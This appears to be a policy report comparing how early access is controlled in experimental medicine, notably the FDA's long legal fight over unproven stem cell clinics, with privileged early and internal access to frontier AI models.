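# Governing Privileged Early Access to Dangerous AI: Lessons from Stem Cell Clinics and Experimental Medicine

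## How medicine and AI control early access, and how buyers get around the controls

Privileged early access is the use of a medical treatment or an AI model before its general release by people or organisations who gained access through their money, position or connections. Wealthy patients have long obtained experimental treatments through legal exemptions, foreign clinics and rewritten laws, and regulators and professional societies have tried a range of responses. The practice is newer in AI and drew wide attention in 2026, when developers gave selected companies and governments early access to some of their strongest models.

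Early access means access ahead of the normal timetable. In medicine, a drug company has to satisfy an outside agency before it tests a drug in people and again before it sells the drug, whereas an AI developer mostly sets its own timetable.

### How a drug reaches patients in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug and, well before that, whether it may test the drug in humans. After testing a compound in the laboratory and in animals, the developer must file an Investigational New Drug application before any human trial. According to *Step 3*, FDA's public guide to clinical research, the application contains the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, trial plans and results of any earlier human research. FDA reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can let the trial start or, in rare cases, place a "clinical hold"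 on it, for example because participants would face unreasonable risk or because the investigators are not qualified.

Trials in people then run in three phases before approval. Phase I involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. It tests how much of the drug people can tolerate and what side effects appear soon after a dose. Phase II tests the drug in up to several hundred patients with the disease, over a few months to two years. It yields early evidence on whether the drug works and more data on side effects, but the groups are too small to establish a benefit. Phase III tests for that benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. It also provides most of the safety data, because small, short studies can miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear.

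According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, about 33% from Phase II and 25 to 30% from Phase III. At those rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials complete all three phases. Companies abandon some drugs for commercial reasons, so not all of the rest are useless or harmful. Still, a patient who buys a drug straight after Phase I is buying one that has a known tolerable dose but will probably never reach pharmacies.

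When a drug gets through clinical trials, its developer files a New Drug Application with reports on every study. According to FDA's *Step 4*, reviewers have six to ten months once the application is complete. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data, and a senior official makes the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, reviewers mainly consider whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing methods assure quality. The FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Studies continue after approval in Phase IV, with several thousand patients.

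The FDA has changed how much evidence it wants before approving a drug. For decades it interpreted a law from the early 1960s as requiring at least two rigorous studies, the second to check that the first was not a fluke. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one would be the default, according to the Associated Press' *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026). The law firm Gibson Dunn adds in *One and Done* that the single trial must be supported by confirmatory evidence, and that two trials had not been a legal requirement since 1997. About 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years had already won approval on one study, and Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, told the Associated Press that the change would mainly affect drugs for common diseases.

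Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued the studies behind all novel approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies per drug was one. Kaplan says this may speed access but worries about the strength of the evidence. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, reports a scheme that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to begin human testing sooner. The line between early and ordinary access is a policy choice, and American regulators have been moving it earlier.

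### How an AI model reaches its users

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build one. They collect and clean training data, then run pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network connect. Post-training refines the model with further examples and feedback that rewards good answers. Developers then add components such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests. They can then deploy the system internally or externally.

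Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work before, or without, releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer, predicts that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model runs in isolation during research, and a safety review precedes each move to a new stage. Once staff use the model for everyday work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. OpenAI also monitors the model's behavior during this period before deciding whether to release it.

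That makes internal deployment partly a trial, somewhat like Phase I for a drug. But a drug in Phase I normally earns its maker nothing, while a developer gets useful work out of a model from the first day of internal deployment and so may be in no hurry to reach the next stage.

The next stage may be a restricted release, in which the developer makes the model available only to selected users, under conditions that it or a government sets. The idea goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in stages and shared it with partners. Louise Marie Hurel recounts this in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, and argues that the restricted releases of 2026 consolidate an existing practice. The last stage, if it happens, is general release, when anyone who accepts the terms and pays the fee can use the model.

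The largest difference from medicine is that OpenAI decides on its own safeguards, whereas a drug company cannot approve its own drug, even though it also has scientists and a board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

The form in which users get the model also matters. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. For controlling early access, the biggest difference is between the first four levels and the last two. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send in requests and get answers back. According to *A Multi-Tiered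 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this arrangement, known as structured access, lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor, and revoke access.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them elsewhere. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the developer can then no longer see how people use the model or trace misuse to its source, and users can remove the safeguards by further training. The developer also cannot undo the release, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. However, Tse and colleagues add that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors. They also note that even the provider of a hosted model can see only a small part of what customers do with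 the answers.

A hosted model is in one respect easier to control than a drug, because the developer can cut off a user in the middle of a task, while nobody can take back a dose once a patient has received it. An open-weight model is harder to control than a drug because anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost.

### What counts as a gray market

A gray market is trade in something genuine through channels that its maker or regulator has not authorised, often where the law is unclear or unenforced. Lawyers know the term from branded goods. *Fighting Gray Market Goods at the ITC* (Frederick and Cheek, 2019) describes importers who buy genuine products in a country where they are cheap and ship them to one where they are expensive. This trade can be lawful. In *K Mart v. Cartier*, the US Supreme Court upheld customs rules that let such goods into the country (Auvil, *Gray Market Goods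 Produced by Foreign Affiliates of the U.S. Trademark Owner*).

Buyers who get around the controls usually do so without the regulator's permission in medicine and without the developer's permission in AI. American clinics, for example, sold stem cell treatments without FDA approval.

A black market deals in goods that are themselves illegal. Glossy, a fashion and beauty trade publication, gives counterfeit, banned and stolen items as examples. A vial of salt water sold under a famous drug's label is a black-market good, while a genuine vial bought abroad and resold without permission is a gray-market good. Buyers may be unable to tell which one they have received, which is one reason gray markets worry regulators even when the product is real.

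Lawful early access is different because whoever controls the product has agreed to it. Trial volunteers have it, as do companies that a developer invites to a preview. A high price alone does not make access early. The price of an approved drug that costs a million dollars a dose may be unjust, but the FDA has already reviewed the drug, and a rich buyer gets it no sooner than a patient whose insurer pays.

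By these definitions, most privileged early access in AI is not a gray market, because the developer chose the preview customers and hired the staff. Only unauthorised resale fits the term. The people involved also differ from those in the medical cases. RUSI's commentary sorts those who get special access to AI into governments, independent evaluators, and the researchers and firms that defend computer systems. It does not include the wealthy private individuals familiar from medicine.

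### Five routes round a control

People who want something before its general release have five ways to get around the rule that blocks them, each with its own drawbacks.

| Route | Illustration | What money buys |
|---|---|---|
| An exemption | A dying patient's doctor applies for an unapproved drug outside a trial | Lawyers and specialists who know the exception and can argue that it applies |
| A border | A patient flies to a country where clinics may sell an unproven intervention, a treatment without adequate trials behind it | Travel, and the foreign clinic's fee |
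| A changed rule | Backers of a treatment persuade a legislature to permit its sale | Lobbying |
| An intermediary | A reseller shares a genuine AI account with users whom the developer does not serve | A place on a list, often under someone else's name |
| Ownership or employment at the developer | An engineer works with a model months before any customer can | Equity, which brings influence; a job brings the access itself |

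Exemptions exist for good reasons, and problems usually arise at their boundaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines American and European AI rules from 2025 and points to research exemptions with unclear boundaries. A company could avoid duties that would otherwise apply by calling a system research, even if its staff rely on it every day.

Buyers can get around controls by jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing the country, state or zone in which to act because its rules are looser. This works well for treatments because patients can travel. In AI, a border may just as well shut users out. RUSI's commentary describes one such case, a US directive of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

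Lobbying to change a rule costs far more than a plane ticket to get one treatment elsewhere, and it affects more people. A new law gives access to everyone who can pay the clinic, including patients who don't know that the treatment lacks trials.

Employees of an AI company can have better access to its models than even its wealthiest shareholders, because owning shares does not itself provide access. Employees may get less restricted models as well as earlier access. Kwon and Casper note that frontier companies often keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request for internal research, whereas customers get models with refusals and filters.

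### Fairness, safety and oversight

Critics of early access make three different complaints about it, and tend to run them together.

Complaints about fairness concern who gets access and who has to wait. They are strongest when supply is short, so that giving a dose to one patient means denying it to another, or when being first is itself an advantage, as for a bank that can search its software for flaws a month before its rivals can. Hurel's questions about AI access are partly about fairness: who sorts users into tiers, by what published criteria, and what can those left out do about it?

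The safety concern is that early access can injure people. In medicine, the person most at risk is generally the patient who bought the treatment, and early access to a drug that has only just finished Phase I may not be an advantage. AI may instead harm strangers and leave the user unhurt, as when someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network.

Oversight concerns whether anyone outside the arrangement can see what is happening and stop it. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must give the FDA detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, while AI companies choose what to tell outsiders about their internal systems. Internal use of these systems may do no harm, but nobody outside the company could tell.

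Early access can be unfair, unsafe or lacking in oversight, and each problem can occur without the others. A lottery for an untested drug would be fair but still dangerous. A developer that gives a well-tested model only to its business partners may injure no one but still treat their competitors unfairly. Engineers could use an unreleased model for a year without incident while no regulator knew it existed. These problems also need different remedies, because a lottery does not make a drug safer and inspections do not reduce the wait for it. It therefore matters which of these problems early access raises in each medical or AI case.

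## Stem cell clinics in the United States and the FDA's legal fight

American clinics have sold unproven stem cell injections without FDA approval since the early 2000s, for conditions from sore knees to Parkinson's disease. Stem cells can divide and develop into more specialised cells, and researchers hope to use them to repair damaged tissue. Many clinics took the cells from the patient's own fat and relied on a one-sentence exemption in a federal regulation, which the FDA had written with ordinary surgery in mind. The FDA publicly rejected the clinics' reading of the exemption in 2014, but the last appeal in the main case did not fail until October 2025.

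### From body fat to injection

The disputed product is stromal vascular fraction (SVF), a liquid mixture of cells and cell debris that clinics make from body fat. Fat tissue consists mostly of fat cells, which sit in a mesh of collagen fibres, but it also contains blood vessels and other cells, including some stem cells. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court for California and other western states, describes how two clinics in Beverly Hills and Rancho Mirage made SVF:

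1. A doctor numbs the patient and removes fat by liposuction.
2. Staff spin the fat in a centrifuge to separate out blood and anaesthetic.
3. They add enzymes and wait 30 minutes while the enzymes break down the mesh and free the cells.
4. They spin the mixture again and throw away the fat cells, which made up most of the tissue.
5. They rinse out as much of the enzyme as they can, concentrate the remaining cells and push the slurry through a filter.
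6. The doctor gives the result back to the patient by injection, intravenous drip or inhalation.

All of this can happen in one visit. The clinics also offered an "expanded" version, in which a cell bank multiplied the cells for later use in the same patient. A Florida company, US Stem Cell, used a similar enzyme process on two ounces of fat, according to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States v. US Stem Cell Clinic, LLC* (2021). The legal dispute centred on the enzyme step, because it destroys the fat's structure but may leave the individual cells unchanged.

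### What Part 1271 requires

Part 1271 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FDA adopted in 2001, governs products made from human cells and tissue and sorts them by risk into three tiers. By default, the FDA regulates a product as a drug, device or biological product, and a new drug must go through the usual trials and approval. A lower-risk product needs no approval, but its maker must register with the FDA and follow rules against spreading infection. Some procedures are exempt altogether.

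*Human Cells, Tissues, and Cellular and Tissue-Based Products*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), sets out four criteria that a product must meet to reach the lower-risk tier. Two of them matter most for the clinics.

The first is minimal manipulation, and its definition depends on the material. Processing of structural tissue, such as fat, must not alter the characteristics that make it useful for reconstruction, repair or replacement. Processing of cells must not alter their relevant biological characteristics. The same laboratory work can therefore meet the standard for cells but fail the one for structural tissue.

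The other is homologous use, which means the material must do the same basic job in the recipient as it did in the donor. Skin from an arm that replaces lost skin on a face qualifies. The FDA judges the maker's intention from labels and advertising, so a clinic that promises to cure a long list of diseases has trouble meeting this requirement, whatever it does in the laboratory.

The remaining criteria restrict mixing the cells with other substances and using cells that act throughout the body or work through their own living activity. The second restriction has an exception for a patient's own cells. The FDA therefore treated a patient's own cells more leniently than a stranger's, but still required minimal manipulation and homologous use.

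The "same surgical procedure" exception fully exempts an establishment that removes cells or tissue from a person and implants "such" cells or tissue in the same person during the same operation. When the FDA proposed the exception in 1997, it reasoned that the risks would generally be no different from those of surgery, and it gave skin and vein grafts as examples. A clinic that believes it qualifies can open without applying for the exception, registering, or telling the FDA what it sells.

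### A business built on an exception

Same-day SVF treatment seemed to fit the exception. The doctor takes fat out of a patient and returns cells from that fat to the same patient a few hours later. If the exception applied, a clinic could skip the trials that take a drug company years.

The California Stem Cell Treatment Center, which ran the Beverly Hills and Rancho Mirage clinics, typically charged $8,900 for one treatment and $41,500 for twelve. Patients paid out of pocket, and the two doctors who founded the business treated thousands of them. The founders advertised SVF for dozens of conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, cancer, asthma and erectile dysfunction, and described the arrangement as "patient-funded investigational research". They also ran the Cell Surgical Network, whose member doctors followed the founders' treatment protocol and bought their cell-isolating machine,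 the "Time Machine", for about $30,000. Turner (2015), in *US Stem Cell Clinics, Patient Safety, and the FDA*, called the network, which already had more than 50 clinics, the most visible example of the trade.

In *Selling Stem Cells in the USA* (2016), Leigh Turner and the cell biologist Paul Knoepfler published the first comprehensive count of American stem cell clinics. They searched the internet for phrases such as "stem cell treatment" and analysed what the companies' websites claimed. As of February 2016, they found 351 businesses with 570 clinics. In MinnPost's *Hundreds of U.S. clinics promote unproven stem cell therapies* (2016), Turner said he would have guessed a much lower number. Until then, the usual story had been about Americans who flew to Mexico, China or Ukraine for treatment.

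The count covers businesses that advertised online, and not all of them were breaking the law. Knoepfler (2016), in *New paper with Leigh Turner shows huge American stem cell clinic industry*, explains that he and Turner tried to leave out companies with FDA permission to run trials, but could not be sure they had, because the FDA keeps that information private. He adds that some clinics probably needed no approval, such as those using largely unmodified bone marrow for orthopaedic problems. He objects to calling the whole industry "non-compliant", partly because the FDA had been unclear, but estimates that tens of thousands of Americans a year might be getting treatments without formal approval.

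The clinics sold early access to anyone with a few thousand dollars, so unfairness between rich and poor was a smaller problem here than safety and the lack of oversight.

### The injuries

The best-documented injuries followed treatment at a private clinic in Sunrise, Florida, in the summer of 2015. Three women in their 70s and 80s had dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually damages central vision, but all could still drive. Each paid $5,000, according to the Foundation Fighting Blindness' *Unregulated Stem-Cell Therapy Causes Severe Vision Loss for Three Florida Women* (2017), and the clinic injected cells from her own fat into both her eyes. Within days the women went to ophthalmologists elsewhere. Their complications included bleeding, raised pressure in the eye, displaced lenses and detached retinas, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology.

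One woman went blind and the other two lost much of their sight, according to HCPLive's *Stem Cell Eye Injections for AMD Led to Blindness, NEJM Reports*, which summarizes a March 2017 article by Ajay Kuriyan and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The clinic had treated both of each woman's eyes, so none of them had an untreated eye to rely on. The New York Times identified the clinic as US Stem Cell, according to VisionAware, a website for people with sight loss. The Ophthalmologist reports that the clinic later confirmed it no longer offered eye treatments.

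The case report *No Severe Adverse Effects from Intravitreally Injected Putative Adipose Tissue-Derived Stem Cells* describes a 56-year-old man who escaped severe harm from these injections, though he had already lost most of his sight to another disease. It also notes four earlier cases at two clinics, in which almost all the injected eyes had bleeding and retinal detachment. These cases are too few to establish a rate of injury, but they show that a patient's own cells can cause serious damage when injected into the wrong place.

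The Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Must Stamp Out Sales of Illegal Regenerative Medicine Products* (2021) counted more than 300 patients injured by unapproved regenerative products of all kinds, including those from donated tissue. Reported harms include infections, disabilities and deaths, according to KQED's *How a Court Ruling Affects California Stem Cell Clinics That Use Unproven Therapies*. Even set against tens of thousands of patients a year, the count can't show whether treatment is fairly safe, because nobody knows how many patients the clinics treated or how many injuries went unreported. When FDA inspectors visited the California clinics in 2017, they found that staff had not properly documented harmful events after SVF treatment.

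The same gap in the records keeps doctors from learning whether the injections help. Early studies of stem cells for osteoarthritis pain and some orthopaedic diseases have had encouraging results, so some customers may have bought a treatment that works. *The American stem cell sell in 2021* (Turner, 2021) argues that the clinics also drew away patients who could have joined proper trials, a serious loss for research on rare diseases.

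### A grace period and a boom

The FDA gave the industry advance notice of its position. In draft guidance in December 2014, it placed SVF from fat outside the surgical exception, and it repeated this in a 2015 warning letter to an affiliate of the California business. It published its final interpretation, *Same Surgical Procedure Exception under 21 CFR 1271.15(b)*, in November 2017. Under that interpretation, a clinic may rinse, clean, size or shape the tissue before putting it back. Further processing usually takes the procedure outside the exception, and the FDA named the use of enzymes to isolate cells as an example.

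The 2017 framework also introduced enforcement discretion, which is a regulator's announced choice not to act against certain violations, usually for a limited time or when the risk is below a certain level. Companies were to use the time to find out whether their products needed approval, and then either apply for it or stop selling. According to BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, the FDA first allowed three years and then extended the period to May 31, 2021 because of the pandemic. The FDA could still act against dangerous sellers during this period.

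Turner counted again as the period was ending. He ran repeated searches from 2016 to 2021, added Google Maps and automatic news alerts, and read the companies' websites. By March 31, 2021, he had found 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics.

| | February 2016 | March 2021 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 351 | 1,480 | 4.2 times |
| Clinics | 570 | 2,754 | 4.8 times |

California, Florida and Texas together had more than a third of the clinics. About 85% of the businesses claimed to relieve pain, 37 advertised treatments for Alzheimer's disease, and 23 marketed treatments for children. Only 56 listed prices, which ranged from $1,200 to $28,000 with a median of $4,000.

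Turner acknowledges that some of the increase comes from better searching. He attributes much of the rest to real growth, because his alerts picked up companies as they announced that they had opened or added stem cells to their services. Taken at face value, the two counts imply about 18 additional businesses a month for five years.

Turner also thinks the grace period encouraged this. Few companies reportedly used it to ask the FDA about their products, and many started selling them, perhaps because they saw that the agency would pursue only a few sellers. The timing fits his explanation, but there is no comparison group, and the trade was already growing before 2017. The treatments were profitable and enforcement had been light for years, so some of the boom would probably have happened anyway.

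Turner lists 14 FDA warning letters, 24 less formal "untitled" letters, letters to about 400 other businesses, and two lawsuits. Even so, most of the businesses in his study were still advertising when he checked after the deadline. He told RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, that some businesses had left the market because of FDA action but far more had entered (*In US, unlicensed stem cell clinic numbers keep climbing*).

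### Two lawsuits with opposite results

In 2018 the FDA sued US Stem Cell in Florida and the California Stem Cell Treatment Center. In each case it alleged that SVF was a drug and that the clinic made it without proper manufacturing controls or adequate labelling.

The trial court decided the Florida case quickly. FDA inspectors had visited the clinic in 2015 and 2017 and found that staff did not keep the environment sterile or test the cells for contamination. The clinic argued only that it was exempt from the manufacturing and labelling rules, not that it had met them. On June 3, 2019, the judge ruled for the FDA without a full trial, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *What comes out, must go back in* (2019), and barred the clinic from selling the treatment until it had FDA approval. This was four years after the eye injections. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the decision on June 2,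 2021, two days after the grace period ended.

In California the trial judge sided with the clinics. He had already rejected the FDA's interpretation in January 2020, and after a seven-day trial he held that the doctors were practising medicine, not manufacturing drugs, and that the surgical exception covered the same-day treatment. The government appealed on October 27, 2022. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Ninth Circuit Appeal in Stem Cell Clinic Case Likely to Have Significant Impact on FDA's Authority* (2022) describes the ruling as a rare defeat for the government. Two scientific societies filed a brief supporting the government, ISSCR's *Brief for International Society for Stem Cell Research* (2023).

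The Ninth Circuit reversed the California judgment on September 27, 2024. Before then, a court order barred one Florida company from selling a procedure that a federal judge in California had ruled was outside FDA regulation, although the same regulation applied in both states. According to the Supreme Court docket for *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States* (2025), the appeals court refused to rehear the case in December 2024, the clinics petitioned the Supreme Court in May 2025, and the justices declined to hear the case on October 14, 2025.

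### Whether a patient's own cells are a drug

The clinics had a serious argument that SVF treatment was a medical procedure rather than a drug, and therefore a matter for the states, which regulate doctors in the United States. A surgeon who moves a vein from a patient's leg to the heart has not made a drug, and few people would call their own cells one. If any material a doctor uses to treat disease were a drug, the clinics argued, a surgeon would have to stop during a vein graft to measure the vein's active ingredients and attach a label.

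The appeals judges based their answer on the statute's definition of drugs, which includes articles "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". The Supreme Court held in 1969 that this definition is as broad as its wording. SVF is an article, and the clinics advertised it as a treatment. As for the vein graft, the FDA can adapt its requirements to unusual products, and it has approved other treatments made from a patient's own stem cells.

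On whether the FDA was regulating the practice of medicine, the Ninth Circuit relied partly on a 2014 decision about a Colorado clinic that grew patients' bone marrow cells and mixed them with an antibiotic. In that case, judges in Washington, DC held that the FDA was regulating the mixture, not the doctor's injection of it. They warned that exempting any product doctors give patients would leave an "enormous gap" in the law. This seems right, within limits, because with such an exemption a drug company could avoid trials by having physicians make its product in their own clinics.

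The clinics did better on the surgical exception. Both sides agreed that the material put back into the patient must be the same as the material removed, but they disagreed about what counted as the removed material. The FDA said it was the fat, which the enzymes had plainly changed. The clinics said it was the cells inside the fat, the only part they had wanted. The trial judge had found that the process did not alter those cells, and the FDA did not challenge that finding on appeal.

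The clinics could also cite the FDA's own 1997 proposal, which promised no oversight for "cells and tissues" that a doctor removes and puts back in a single operation. Cells almost never come out of the body without the surrounding tissue, so the word "cells" would mean very little unless doctors were allowed to separate the two. The FDA replied that egg cells can come out alone, but Judge Michelle Friedland pointed out in a separate opinion that doctors do not generally remove and replace a patient's eggs in one operation. She thought both interpretations were reasonable and sided with the FDA only because courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of its own ambiguous rule.

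Her two colleagues found the purpose of the exception persuasive. The FDA had exempted operations that carry no more than the ordinary risk of surgery, and processing adds risk. The clinics' reading would exempt surgeons who did no processing and also any laboratory that finished on the same day, however many steps it put the tissue through.

This is the better reading, though not an obvious one. Using a patient's own cells removes the danger of catching a disease from a donor, but it does not prevent contamination in the laboratory. The clinic in Sunrise had injected the women with their own cells.

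In the Florida case, the clinic's advertising further weakened its defense. The clinic argued that it also qualified for the lower-risk tier because the cells would perform the same regenerative function after injection as before. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with the clinic that it should compare stem cells with stem cells, not with fat. But the clinic had marketed the treatment for Parkinson's disease, diabetes, stroke and many other conditions, and the judges did not believe that cells in body fat normally treat those.

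### How long the answer took

The length of the dispute depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Time until the Supreme Court's refusal |
|---|---|
| FDA adopts Part 1271, January 2001 | 24 years 9 months |
| Draft guidance places SVF outside the exception, December 2014 | 10 years 10 months |
| Final guidance, November 2017 | 7 years 11 months |
| FDA sues the California clinics, 2018 | About 7 years |

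December 2014 is the fairest date to start counting from, because by then the FDA knew about the business and had publicly stated its position. The agency took more than three of the next eleven years to sue. The California trial court then had the case for about four years, the appeal took almost two, and the clinics' attempts to overturn the result took another year. The FDA had no injunction against the California clinics between the lawsuit and the appeals ruling, so patients could keep buying a treatment the agency considered illegal. In Florida, by contrast, the FDA had an injunction about a year after suing.

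The FDA's victory was limited. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Gonzalez (2024) notes in *Ninth Circuit Upholds FDA's Authority to Regulate Stem Cell Clinic Treatments* that the appeals judges sent the California case back to the trial court, which could still consider whether SVF belongs in the lower-risk tier. Ropes & Gray point out that clinics might have a stronger claim to the exception if they separate fat mechanically instead of with enzymes. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also made it easier for new companies to challenge old regulations.

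The rule itself may change. The Congressional Research Service's *Ninth Circuit Rules on FDA Regulation of HCT/Ps* (2025) describes an industry proposal, raised at an FDA workshop in February 2025, that would have set lighter evidence requirements for some cell products. Meanwhile, some states have passed laws permitting certain unapproved treatments.

The rulings also covered only part of the market. In Turner's 2021 count, 437 businesses, or about 30%, sold cells from the patient's own fat. Bone marrow cells were sold by 671 businesses, and some of those sales were probably legal. Products from umbilical cords or cord blood were sold by 350, and amniotic products by 260. The surgical exception could not cover birth tissue, because it comes from someone other than the patient.

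Since 2022 the FDA has directed much of its oversight of cell therapy at sellers of birth-tissue products, according to *FDA warns more perinatal cell therapy firms* (2023). On August 14, 2026, the agency issued a warning letter, *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), about an Arizona group that made or distributed three products from umbilical cord and one from cord blood. The FDA called the products unapproved drugs and unlicensed biological products and listed serious manufacturing violations. It sent the letter eight months after its inspection ended. In May 2024 the FDA inspected a Florida company that sold umbilical cord products, and it sent its letter, *New Life Medical Services, LLC* (2025), sixteen months later.

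Companies can ignore such letters for a while, but the government has stronger tools when it can prove deception. It has used them in two cases that did not depend on whether a patient's own fat is a drug. Ropes & Gray describe an executive who kept selling cord blood products after two warning letters, with false marketing claims about their safety and an FDA inspection. He pleaded guilty in July 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison. In the other case, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, recovered nearly $515,000 for customers of another California seller in 2019.

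## Professional societies, unproven clinics and embryo editing

The FDA can ask a judge to close a clinic. Scientific societies, medical licensing boards and advertising companies have weaker or narrower powers. All three have tried to restrain the trade in unproven stem cell treatments, with little visible effect on the number of clinics. Some of the same societies now want a worldwide pause on making children from genetically edited embryos. They face privately funded companies, and most of the risk would fall on a person who has not been born.

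### What ISSCR asks of doctors and scientists

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a nonprofit founded in 2002, had about 4,500 members in 80 countries by 2023, including scientists, doctors, ethicists and business leaders. Its rules on treating patients appear in *Clinical Translation of Stem Cell-based Interventions* (2025), part of a longer set of guidelines. The society condemns giving patients unproven interventions outside research, especially commercially, as a matter of professional ethics. If a clinic substantially alters cells or uses them to serve a new function in the body, ISSCR wants trials and a regulator's review first. Like the FDA, it includes cells extracted from fat with enzymes in this group.

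The guidelines leave a small opening for what ISSCR calls medical innovation, in which a doctor tries something new on a very few seriously ill patients. The doctor may use an approved therapy for a new purpose, or barely altered cells that do their usual job. The doctor may also use an unapproved therapy through expanded access, the US route, also called compassionate use, by which a seriously ill patient gets an unapproved drug outside a trial with FDA permission. In each case the doctor needs, among other things:

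- a written plan that explains why the treatment has a reasonable chance of success
- approval from experts with no stake in the procedure, and from a review board, a group meant to be independent that must approve an experimental treatment before it goes ahead
- a patient who does not qualify for an existing trial
- a hospital whose leaders support the attempt and answer for it
- insurance or other money to cover any injury
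- a commitment to share the results, bad ones included, and to start a formal trial after a very small number of patients

The California clinics that the FDA sued would have failed several of these tests because they treated thousands of paying patients and kept poor records of harm. But ISSCR has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, so it asks governments and professional bodies to enforce the rules.

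### A plan to vet clinics

ISSCR once tried to check clinics itself. In June 2010 it opened a website called Submit a Clinic. Patients could submit a clinic's name, and the society would ask whether the clinic had a medical ethics committee and whether an agency such as the FDA oversaw it. ISSCR would then post the answers online.

Ledford's *Stem-Cell Scientists Grapple with Clinics Offering Unproved Therapies* (2011) reports that lawyers answered some of the first inquiries with letters disputing the society's authority to ask. ISSCR was advised that its legal position was sound, but Elaine Fuchs, a former president, said everyone recognised that lawsuits would quickly use up its limited resources. The society shelved the project in February 2011, after about eight months. When the stem cell researcher Irving Weissman asked members at that year's annual meeting whether to risk litigation,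 they could not agree.

The threat of a lawsuit was enough to end ISSCR's scheme, even though the society had not proposed to judge whether the treatments worked and an honest clinic could have answered its questions in a short letter. Individual critics were cautious too. Timothy Caulfield, who studies health law at the University of Alberta, told Ledford that he did not name clinics in his articles. Scientific societies lack the statutory authority and government lawyers that back an FDA official's letter to a clinic.

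Some researchers worried that patients would now turn to the International Cellular Medicine Society, an organisation of patients and physicians that offered to accredit stem cell clinics. One of its founders was the medical director of Regenerative Sciences, the Colorado clinic that lost to the FDA in the 2014 appeal. Patients who wanted an independent opinion could therefore end up relying on a body close to the industry.

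Clinics have found other ways to look respectable. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Regenerative and Stem Cell Therapy Practices* (2018) lists what researchers have called "tokens of scientific legitimacy". A clinic may join a real scientific society, announce that its product has passed an ethics review, or register a trial mainly to attract paying participants. *An analysis of stem cell training programs for physicians in the US* adds the courses that some clinics sell to other doctors. A society can therefore help the businesses it opposes if it doesn't check who uses its name.

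After 2011, ISSCR relied more on informing patients and doctors. It publishes a patient handbook and a list of questions to ask a clinic, and it planned articles for family doctors. The effect is hard to judge because counts of clinics do not show how many patients read the handbook and decided against treatment.

### The brief to the Ninth Circuit

In June 2023 ISSCR joined the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), which has more than 3,000 members, in a brief supporting the FDA's appeal against the California clinics. ISCT (2023) said the brief was meant to give the court accurate and current science.

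ISSCR and ISCT disputed the trial judge's finding that the enzymes left the cells unaltered, a finding the FDA had not challenged. They argued that enzymes cut proteins from the surface of cells, which changes how the cells stick together, exchange signals and survive. They added that the cells normally form part of blood vessels and cannot carry blood once a clinic has separated them. In the "expanded" version, most of the cells die in the laboratory and a rare type multiplies, so the patient gets back a different mixture of cells.

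The societies also questioned the clinics' advertising in their brief. Cells from fat can produce bone, fat and cartilage in a laboratory, so the societies saw no reason to expect them to repair nerves, lungs or kidneys.

The government won in 2024, but mainly on arguments the FDA itself had made, so the brief may have changed little. Filing it was at least a safer way to criticise a clinic than Submit a Clinic, because the law generally protects arguments made in court from defamation claims.

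### How often licensing boards act

State medical boards do have government power, but over doctors rather than products. A board can take away the licence a doctor needs to inject anyone, without having to prove that fat cells are a drug. In principle, this is a quicker remedy than the FDA's.

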